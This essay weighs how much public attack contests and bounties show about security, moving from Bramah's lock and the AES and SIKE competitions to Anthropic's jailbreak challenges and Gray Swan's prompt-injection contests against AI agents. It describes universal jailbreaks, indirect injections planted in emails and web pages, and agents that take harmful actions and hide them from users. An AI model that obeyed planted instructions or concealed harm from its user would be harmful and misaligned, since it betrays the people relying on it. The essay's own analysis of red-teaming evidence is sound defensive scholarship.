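The London locksmith Joseph Bramah put a padlock in his shop window in Piccadilly and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) dates the lock to 1790, while the Science Museum Group's record for *Bramah padlock and key* gives 1801. The key had to push 18 sliders to exactly the right depths. *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006) puts the number of possible settings at more than 470 million. Nobody had won the prize by 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and asked to try.

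Bramah's successors gave Hobbs up to thirty days alone with the lock, which they fixed between boards so that he could reach only the keyhole. He opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. He put a turning force on the mechanism, felt which sliders resisted, and set them one at a time. This let him avoid searching through the lock's 470 million settings, a number that measured its strength only against someone guessing keys.

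The lock's long record was weak evidence of security because hardly anyone had tested it. An account in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* says that the lock had stayed in the window so long "without an experiment having been attempted" that Hobbs's proposal surprised the firm. Yet some people probably had the skill to pick it. Kastner notes that in 1817 someone found a way to pick ordinary Bramah locks and advertised the service to owners who had lost their keys.

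Hobbs picked Bramah's lock, but that did not prove that burglars would. According to the account in Price, no thief could have had the facilities Hobbs was given, and the Great Exhibition's jury had similar doubts. The Linda Hall Library adds that a lock which takes 51 hours to pick is fairly good, and that Bramah's sales did not suffer. A report of a successful attack is therefore much more useful if it includes the time, tools and access that the attacker needed.

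The firm protested that the lock was old and lacked three later improvements. Hobbs replied that it was identical to the locks Bramah was still selling. The firm then put a modified lock in the window and renewed the challenge. According to Hobbs, whose comments Price prints as footnotes, the new lock contained a trap that would jam the mechanism if even the true key had a little dust on it. If he was right, the lock might have resisted every attack and still been unreliable for its owner. Anyone testing a system's resistance to attack also has to check that it still does its ordinary job.

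Hobbs's employer, Day & Newell of New York, also had a challenge lock at the exhibition. Garbutt, a respected London locksmith, examined the lock in pieces, had a smaller one of the same type to practise on, and worked for up to thirty days with £200 at stake, but he failed to open it. His failure was much better evidence of security than Bramah's undisturbed window display, because an able person had certainly tried. But the American locksmith Linus Yale picked the Day & Newell lock soon after the exhibition, reportedly with only a wooden stick.

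### Schneier's objections

Software companies revived the locksmiths' method in the 1990s, offering prizes to anyone who could crack their codes or break through their firewalls. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who ran a security consultancy, argues in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) that such contests are "a terrible way to demonstrate security", and he gives three reasons.

Contest rules are often unfair to attackers. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count an attack as successful if it shows that the system is weaker than advertised. Contests often hide the design and recognise only one kind of win. In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted message and offered a prize for decrypting it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly. Their main methods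 needed samples of the same text in both plain and encrypted form, which the contestants did not have.

Schneier also objects that nobody controls the entrants' effort. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same attacks or been incompetent. The sponsor usually can't tell, so the number of entrants is a poor measure of how thoroughly the system was tested.

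His remaining reason is that experts have little financial incentive to enter. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for a competent analyst in 1998, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, and he thought that too short even to read the code. A $1 million prize would pay for about four years of full-time work, but few companies could afford it. The analyst might also find nothing, lose to a faster rival or face a sponsor who refused to pay. Experts could do better by taking paid work, or by attacking a widely used system and publishing the result.

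*Re* (1998), a reply to the essay on the Cypherpunks mailing list, added that a successful attacker might keep quiet, because someone who finds a flaw before a product ships may gain far more by waiting to use it until after release. Schneier gives a similar example of a burglar who breaks into his house to win a prize, looks around, and decides to come back when there is something more valuable to steal.

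Schneier had a stake in the argument because his company sold the kind of analysis he recommended, but his reasons don't depend on that. He also made exceptions for contests that avoided these faults. He praised the company RSA's public challenges to factor large numbers because researchers already wanted to work on the problem. For Twofish, a cipher he had helped design, he offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis. Entrants had the complete design and did not have to break it in a particular way.

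Some of his objections are weaker for AI than others. Most people who misuse a commercial chatbot see only what it writes back, so a contest that hides the model's inner workings can still be realistic. The company also records every conversation, so it can estimate how long people tried and notice unreported successes. The objection about money is harder to answer, because skilled attackers can still choose to work elsewhere.

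### How much an unclaimed prize is worth

The result of Schneier's imaginary burglary contest is some evidence of security if there was some chance that a capable burglar had tried, so his conclusion that the contest "proved nothing" is too strong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a system has a serious flaw or has none. If there is a flaw, a skilled attacker who enters the contest will find and report it 80% of the time. Let q be the chance that such an attacker enters, and assume that nobody else could succeed. A flawed system then survives with probability 1 − 0.8q, and a sound one always survives. After an unclaimed prize, the probability of a flaw is

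(1 − 0.8q) ÷ (2 − 0.8q).

If q is 10%, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to about 48%. If q is 90%, it falls to about 22%. The prize and the outcome are the same in both cases, so an announcement that nobody won is nearly useless without evidence about who took part. A single success raises the probability of a flaw to 100% whatever q is.

The same calculation can account for Schneier's other concerns. If a skilled attacker is 90% likely to enter but would keep a discovery secret half the time, the probability of a flaw after an unclaimed prize is about 39% instead of 22%. If three skilled attackers are certain to enter, work independently and all fail, the probability is under 1%. But if all three try the same approach, their failures may be no stronger evidence than one attacker's, which would leave the probability at about 17%.

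The conclusion also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the challenge. An observer who knows that attackers have broken most similar systems might start out 90% sure that this one has a flaw. Even with a 90% chance that a skilled attacker entered, that observer would still be 72% sure of a flaw if nobody claimed the prize.

### Years of open analysis

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs competitions that avoid most of the problems Schneier objects to. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new standard cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted fifteen designs in 1998 and published them in full. Any weakness counted against a design, and the designers had good reason to look for faults in their rivals' entries. At the first conference, cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, almost as soon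 as its designers presented it. NIST chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, in October 2000.

Researchers did the work without a large cash prize because a successful attack on a prominent cipher can be published and can make a career. In the calculation above, q stayed close to one for years for many attackers with different methods. The work continued after the competition. By 2011 the best general attack on the full cipher was only about four times faster than trying every key, which is still far beyond what any computer can do.

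SIKE shows the limit of this kind of evidence. It was a method for agreeing on secret keys, meant to resist quantum computers and based on an idea cryptographers had published in 2011. Its designers entered it in NIST's competition for such methods in 2017. It survived three rounds of public analysis, and in July 2022 NIST selected it for a fourth. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

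The attack on SIKE relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed, but nobody had previously connected the two. In 2021 Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately weakened version of SIKE, and the new attack broke it within minutes. Earlier in 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM, had also broken the proposed basic version of Rainbow, a finalist in the same competition, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. Rainbow was a digital signature scheme whose design dated from 2005.

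Open analysis is still a useful test despite these failures, because the competition exposed both flaws before NIST had made either method a standard, and a private review might well have missed them. But analysts can only rule out the attacks they think of, and specialists who have read the same papers tend to think of similar ones. Eleven years of work by many people had made a flaw in SIKE less likely, but not by as much as eleven years of independent attempts would have. A record of withstanding attacks also becomes weaker evidence when attackers gain a new method, as Bramah's firm discovered.

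### Strong play and purpose-trained opponents

A system can also have a long public record against skilled opponents who were not looking for its particular weaknesses. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of AI players for the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams.

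The system's record is excellent evidence of how it would do against the next ordinary team under the same rules, which allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters. It is weaker evidence about the worst case. The 42 losses were to only 29 teams. The average team played two or three games, so if every game had carried the same small risk, nearly every loss would have been to a different team. Some teams could evidently beat the system more than once. They may have been better players who played more games, or they may have found tactics that it handled badly. Teams had only four days to develop such tactics, and they could not download the system to practise against it.

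KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. In the version of the work they presented in 2023, this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position, involving a large ring of stones, that KataGo misjudged.

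Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to exploit the weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, with no computer help during play. Top professionals would normally lose to such a program. KataGo had become extremely strong by playing millions of games, most of them against copies of itself, but the flaw remained because strong players seldom create such positions. Its record was therefore a good guide to how it would do against its next normal opponent, but not against Pelrine.

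Later repairs had limited success. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and the updated program learned to defend against the original attacker. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the researchers who had found the flaw, trained a new attacker that beat the updated program in 91% of games. They then tried repeatedly training attacker and defender against each other, but a new attacker still won 81% of games. When they replaced the program's neural network with one of a different type, an attacker won 78%.

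An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes approach to suit it, is a much harder test than many ordinary opponents. A repair that stops every known attack has passed a static test, but someone has to attack the repaired system afresh to find out whether the underlying weakness is fixed.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to break its rules. The defence consisted of classifiers, additional AI models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, in which a single approach gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Someone trying to make a weapon would need many such answers.

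Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier private trial in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on all ten. But the prototype cost a lot to run, and it was safe partly because it refused so many requests, including too many harmless ones.

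Anthropic then built a more practical version. In an automated test on 10,000 prepared attacks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The increase in refusals of ordinary requests was too small to be statistically significant. The public could attack this version from 3 to 10 February, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

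Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have announced that hundreds of people had failed to break its defence. The earlier trial of the prototype may likewise have found no universal jailbreak because it stopped too soon. Attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of effort against the public version. At that rate, 3,000 hours of effort would produce none about 44% of the time. The versions and the attackers were different, so the prototype may have been stronger, but the earlier trial was weak evidence of it.

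Anthropic points out that the challenge made some things easier for attackers than in real life. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated its defences. But a criminal has no seven-day deadline and would not report a success.

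The programmer Simon Willison raised a different objection after the private trial. He was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The public results support this to some extent. Anthropic counts 339 participants and reports that 339 people passed the first level, so everyone it counted got at least one forbidden answer. The number who tried and got none is unknown. Anthropic's narrower standard is reasonable for a threat that requires many correct steps, but a system can meet it and still give some harmful answers.

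### What later rounds found

Anthropic kept testing its classifiers with paid outsiders. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. It counts a weakness as high-risk if one method gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. A universal jailbreak has to do this for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
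|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial, so blocking everything does not explain its results. It had the lowest rate of high-risk weaknesses of the four systems, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest, but the counts are too small to show that it was better than the two-stage version. If its true rate had been the same as that version's, the chance of finding at most one such weakness in 198,000 attempts would have been about 48%. Even at the oldest version's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards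 between some rounds.

The two-stage version is a direct test of Schneier's argument. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty drew many attempts, but not the kind that could break the system. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the experts' success, since readers could not have learned of it from the bounty result alone.

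### Bounties as a standing offer

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly offered money for universal jailbreaks. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for attacks on the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI offered the same amount for its ChatGPT agent in *Bio bug bounty* and for GPT-5 in *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Both OpenAI programs offered the $25,000 to the first entrant to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts.

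The terms have changed since then. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), entrants needed answers to only five questions, and only attacks on the version of the model in OpenAI's desktop coding program counted. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not report in its announcement how many people took part in the earlier rounds, how long they worked or whether anyone won. Outsiders therefore can't estimate q, so the bounty's existence gives them hardly any evidence of strength.

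At Schneier's 1998 rate, $50,000 pays for 400 hours of expert work. In the rounds that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants who found universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours against the oldest version and 100 hours against the next. The money may therefore attract an expert who expects to succeed, but not one who thinks the odds are poor. OpenAI also pays researchers up to $172,000 for an exceptional security vulnerability in its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). An expert with both sets of skills might reasonably look for software bugs first.

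The launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much the outcome of a challenge depends on what counts as a break. SecurityWeek reported that outside participants in a bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had tested Fable 5 and its more restricted sister model for thousands of hours, with the same result. Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*).

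According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Both the bounty result and Pliny's claim could be partly right, since someone can get a model to answer a question it should refuse without finding a universal jailbreak or learning anything dangerous. But when the company that made the system also decides what counts as a success, outsiders need to see its standard.

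Anthropic has since published a draft scale for scoring jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and invited researchers to submit any they find. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A narrow jailbreak can still receive a score, which partly meets Willison's objection. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other tools scores 0, however cleverly it evades the safeguards.

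## What have public contests to attack AI systems found?

Anthropic and OpenAI offered their bounties for attacks on their own products. Other organisers have included many companies' models in a single contest and published the number of attempted and successful attacks. Readers can use those counts to calculate how often the models failed under attack, which they can't do from an unclaimed prize.

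An early contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people each had 50 minutes to attack a randomly chosen model from one of eight developers. They held 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges. ITPro Today reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into making false statements.

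Together the participants had nearly 1,900 hours, about half the time people spent on Anthropic's public challenge in 2025. But each person had only 50 minutes, so hardly anyone could study a model and adapt to it. In that time, visitors usually failed to get a model to break its rules, which is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would do.

### Two contests for AI agents

Later contests lasted weeks and moved from chatbots to agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's 44 scenarios, in which agents had simulated tools and a policy to follow. One agent, for example, had to keep a patient's medical records from other patients. Participants attacked 22 models without knowing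 which was which and competed for $171,800 in prizes.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and about 62,000 (3.4%) worked. Every model repeatedly showed every kind of forbidden behaviour the contest tested. An AI system judged the entries first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Gray Swan (2025) called it the largest public evaluation of the safety of AI agents to date.

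Indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, worked best. They succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Indirect attacks also matter more to ordinary users, because they usually harm the agent's owner, who has done nothing wrong.

Gray Swan's next large study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), concentrated on indirect prompt injections. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack generally counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker wins if the agent marks an important deadline notice as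 read and leaves it out of its summary.

After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Attackers again broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures are now more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a product.

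### What an attack success rate means

Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker can eventually succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses this formula to convert some of the 2026 rates into the number of attempts an attacker would need.

| Model | Attack success rate | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
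|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 69 | 299 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 53 | 229 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 15 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 8 | 34 |

The difference between 8 attempts and 139 matters little to an attacker who can automate the work. It matters more when each attempt has a downside for the attacker, such as the risk that the developer will notice a suspicious message and close the account that sent it.

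The rate also depends on what the organisers count as an attempt. In the 2026 contest, participants could try an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Of all attempts, 3.2% succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted. Zou and colleagues give an average rate of 12.7% for the 2025 contest, but they divide the successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Much of the gap between that 12.7% and the 3.2% for 2026 could therefore come from the difference in counting, not from agents becoming more secure.

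Both figures measure how hard it is to find an attack that works, not how often a model typically fails. Once found, an attack may succeed far more often. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break. Someone might therefore need 139 attempts to find an attack that works on Claude Opus 4.5, but only about two more to use it again.

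### Why the attempts were not independent

The figure of 139 is an average over scenarios that differed widely. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the contest's two main rounds. If they had spread their roughly 12,000 attempts evenly, the success rate in those 13 would have been about 1.4%, enough for an even chance of success after 49 attempts. In each of the other 24, about 320 attempts would have failed. By the rule of three, the success rate in any one of those 24 could still be as high as 0.9%, so attackers might have broken some of them in a longer contest.

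The attackers differed at least as much as the scenarios. Suppose half of them succeed on 1% of attempts and the other half never succeed, for an average rate of 0.5%. After 139 attempts, an attacker from the first group has a 75% chance of at least one success, so an attacker picked at random has a 38% chance. Applying the simple formula to the average rate gives 50%.

In the 2026 contest, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414 participants. The total of 464 participants is therefore a poor guide to how many people tested the models seriously. The results might have been quite different if a dozen of the most active participants had not taken part.

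Many attempts were also near copies of one another. The organisers removed a repeated attack only if the text was identical and aimed at the same model and scenario. They found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These count as 63 successes, but a developer might be able to fix them as a single weakness. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

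This dependence makes the published rates less precise than they appear. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate for attacks on agents that use software tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is that narrow only if nearly every attempt counts as separate evidence. But so much of the work came from 50 people, many of whom reused their own ideas, that a second contest with different entrants could easily produce a rate outside it.

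### More attempts, more successes

For every model in the 2026 contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a contest twice as long would probably have produced about twice as many. The attackers showed no sign of running out of successful attacks, and the organisers conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained pressure.

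Twice as many successful attacks would not necessarily have meant twice as many weaknesses found, because a slightly altered attack counted as a new success. Participants could keep raising the total for weeks with one good idea. Several models' totals began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. If the contest had stopped at 4,000 attempts per model, those models would have looked safer, much as Anthropic's classifiers would have if its own challenge had ended after five days.

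The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is harder to inflate by repetition. It was 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This share can only rise as a contest goes on, so it compares models fairly only if they faced similar effort. Here the effort was mostly similar. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates.

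### What the attackers knew

Participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the agent's whole conversation with its user before writing the attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. A criminal would first have to learn which tools the agent had, or the address of the email to tamper with. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the additional filters that often protect commercial products. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker gets one message and cannot respond to what the agent does next.

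That is a sensible warning against reading 8.5% as a forecast of real crime. But the figure is an upper bound only in some respects, because a real attacker may have several turns, more time or better automated tools.

The requirement to hide the harm lowered the rates too. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the other conditions in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and met the other conditions in about a quarter of those. Concealment matters a great deal if the user could undo the damage after reading an honest report. If the agent has already sent a confidential file to a stranger, an honest report comes too late, and the relevant figure is the rate of harmful actions, whether or not they were hidden.

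The judging could have overstated or understated how often attacks succeeded. In most scenarios, a program checked what the agent did, and an AI model then scored its final answer from 0 to 10 on each condition. An answer passed if every score was above 7, a threshold the organisers took from earlier contests without testing it on the new data. They also tried each attack only once per model, although the same attack can work one time and fail the next.

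### Are more capable models harder to break?

In both Gray Swan contests, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

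With only 13 models, this is weak evidence in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data fit both a fairly strong link and no link. Individual comparisons are more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. In the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was not proportionally harder to break than GPT-4o, although it was about ten times larger. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist better in 2026, with attack success rates falling from 1.3% for Haiku to 0.5% for Opus. The organisers think that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

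The ranking also depends on the type of task. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, compared with 8.9% when it called software tools. Much of its high overall rate came from the computer-use scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 was also weaker when operating a computer (1.1%) than when calling tools (0.6%). Across all models, attackers had the least success against coding agents. A company choosing an agent to write software would learn more from the coding results than from the overall ranking.

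### Attacks that carry over

After the 2026 contest, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 of these attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

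Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness that many models share. That is plausible, but differences in scenario difficulty may explain part of the pattern. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 all came from 13 scenarios, which may have been the easiest for attackers whatever the model. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario.

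A developer cannot show that a strong model is secure by testing it with attacks that worked on a weak one. None of the 276 attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although people who attacked it directly succeeded about 60 times. An attack that works on one of the best-defended models, however, has a good chance of working unchanged on weaker ones. If a company runs two different agents as a check on each other, the same attack may therefore defeat both.

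Successful attacks also worked on models outside the contest. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from 2025 and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most approached 100% when tested with ten.

Newer models may do much better against such a collection. In the 2026 tests, 16% of the old attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is progress against those attacks, but nobody had yet tried to find new ones for Gemini 3 Pro, as they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

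### Defences that had passed static tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how misleading it can be to test defences with old attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but many had used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks not designed for the defence. When the team adapted its own automated attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

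The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 participants attacked ten models and five of the defences for prizes of up to $8,000. Participants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The researchers could compare three kinds of attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The fixed attack that came with a standard benchmark succeeded against none of them. An automated search, allowed 800 tries at each, succeeded against 69%, and at least one participant succeeded against each combination.

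Human participants as a group outperformed the search program partly because there were hundreds of them with different ideas, while the program ran only once per case. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program but less than the participants combined, and the other two did worse than the program.

Most individual attempts by the crowd still failed. With a defence called Spotlighting, which marks the text an agent should trust, fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. Even if a vendor truthfully advertised that it had stopped 99% of attacks by hundreds of people, a customer could still lose data to the remaining 1%.

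The contest also tested undefended versions of the same models. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, attackers succeeded more often against the defended version. This doesn't prove that the defences did harm, because participants chose where to focus their effort and may have reused attacks that had worked elsewhere. But a strong defence would have clearly lowered the success rate. With MELON, one of the five defences, the rate fell for five of the six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still found 69 attacks that got past MELON, and an automated search that used knowledge of how it works succeeded 95% of the time.

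Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test of this kind can never prove a defence robust, only fail to break it. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper on a public contest organised by Microsoft, similarly complains that researchers have proposed many defences but seldom tested them systematically against adaptive attackers.

People may no longer be better than machines at attacking AI systems, as they were in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model it trained to attack its other models because human red teaming could not keep up. OpenAI also reported that its latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to tell them apart. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done very well on the tests used at the time, so such scores are mainly a reason to look for stronger attackers.

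### Useful evidence or security theatre?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, helped analyse the 2026 contest. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, it calls such contests valuable for assessing and improving security because they bring in adaptive attackers. CAISI also thinks the differences between models can help users decide which to adopt.

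Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, were more sceptical of red teaming in general. They reviewed recent cases in the AI industry and the research literature, and found that important questions remained open about what the term meant and what role red teaming should play in regulation. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively to make AI safer, but they object to presenting it as a cure for every possible risk. They say this verges on "security theater", meaning measures that appear to protect people but don't.

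These positions conflict less than they seem to, since CAISI recommends contests for a specific threat, not as a general cure. The Gray Swan contests also lack the main feature of theatre, a result that flatters the people who staged it. Attackers broke models from several of the sponsoring companies, and the published papers name those models. The charge of theatre would fit a company that used a low attack success rate from such a contest to advertise its agent as safe in ordinary use, which the contests did not test.

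The 2023 DEF CON event is more open to the criticism because its short sessions drew a lot of publicity but involved rather little testing of each model. The organisers held a second contest in 2024. In *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the second contest's greater attention to process and rigour as a step in the right direction, but still wanted to know how companies were making sure that red teaming would prevent harm.

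### The relaunched Arena

Gray Swan runs its contests on a website called the Arena, which it relaunched on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first competition after the relaunch was on indirect prompt injection and was the company's largest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize fund of the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

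Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking AI systems had become much harder since the Arena opened in September 2024. In the first contest, attackers broke some models within minutes, and clever attackers could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. The most successful participant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill because participants have to set up the agent's environment, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

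The Arena's online community of about 15,000 people has not shrunk, though Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of effort by the company. The relaunched site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to paid testing. This may bring in new talent, but it also means that a contest could attract a record number of entrants while having fewer experts than before.

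Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site for the company's test results, reports on a newer contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 231 attempts on the first and 6 on the second to have at least an even chance of success.

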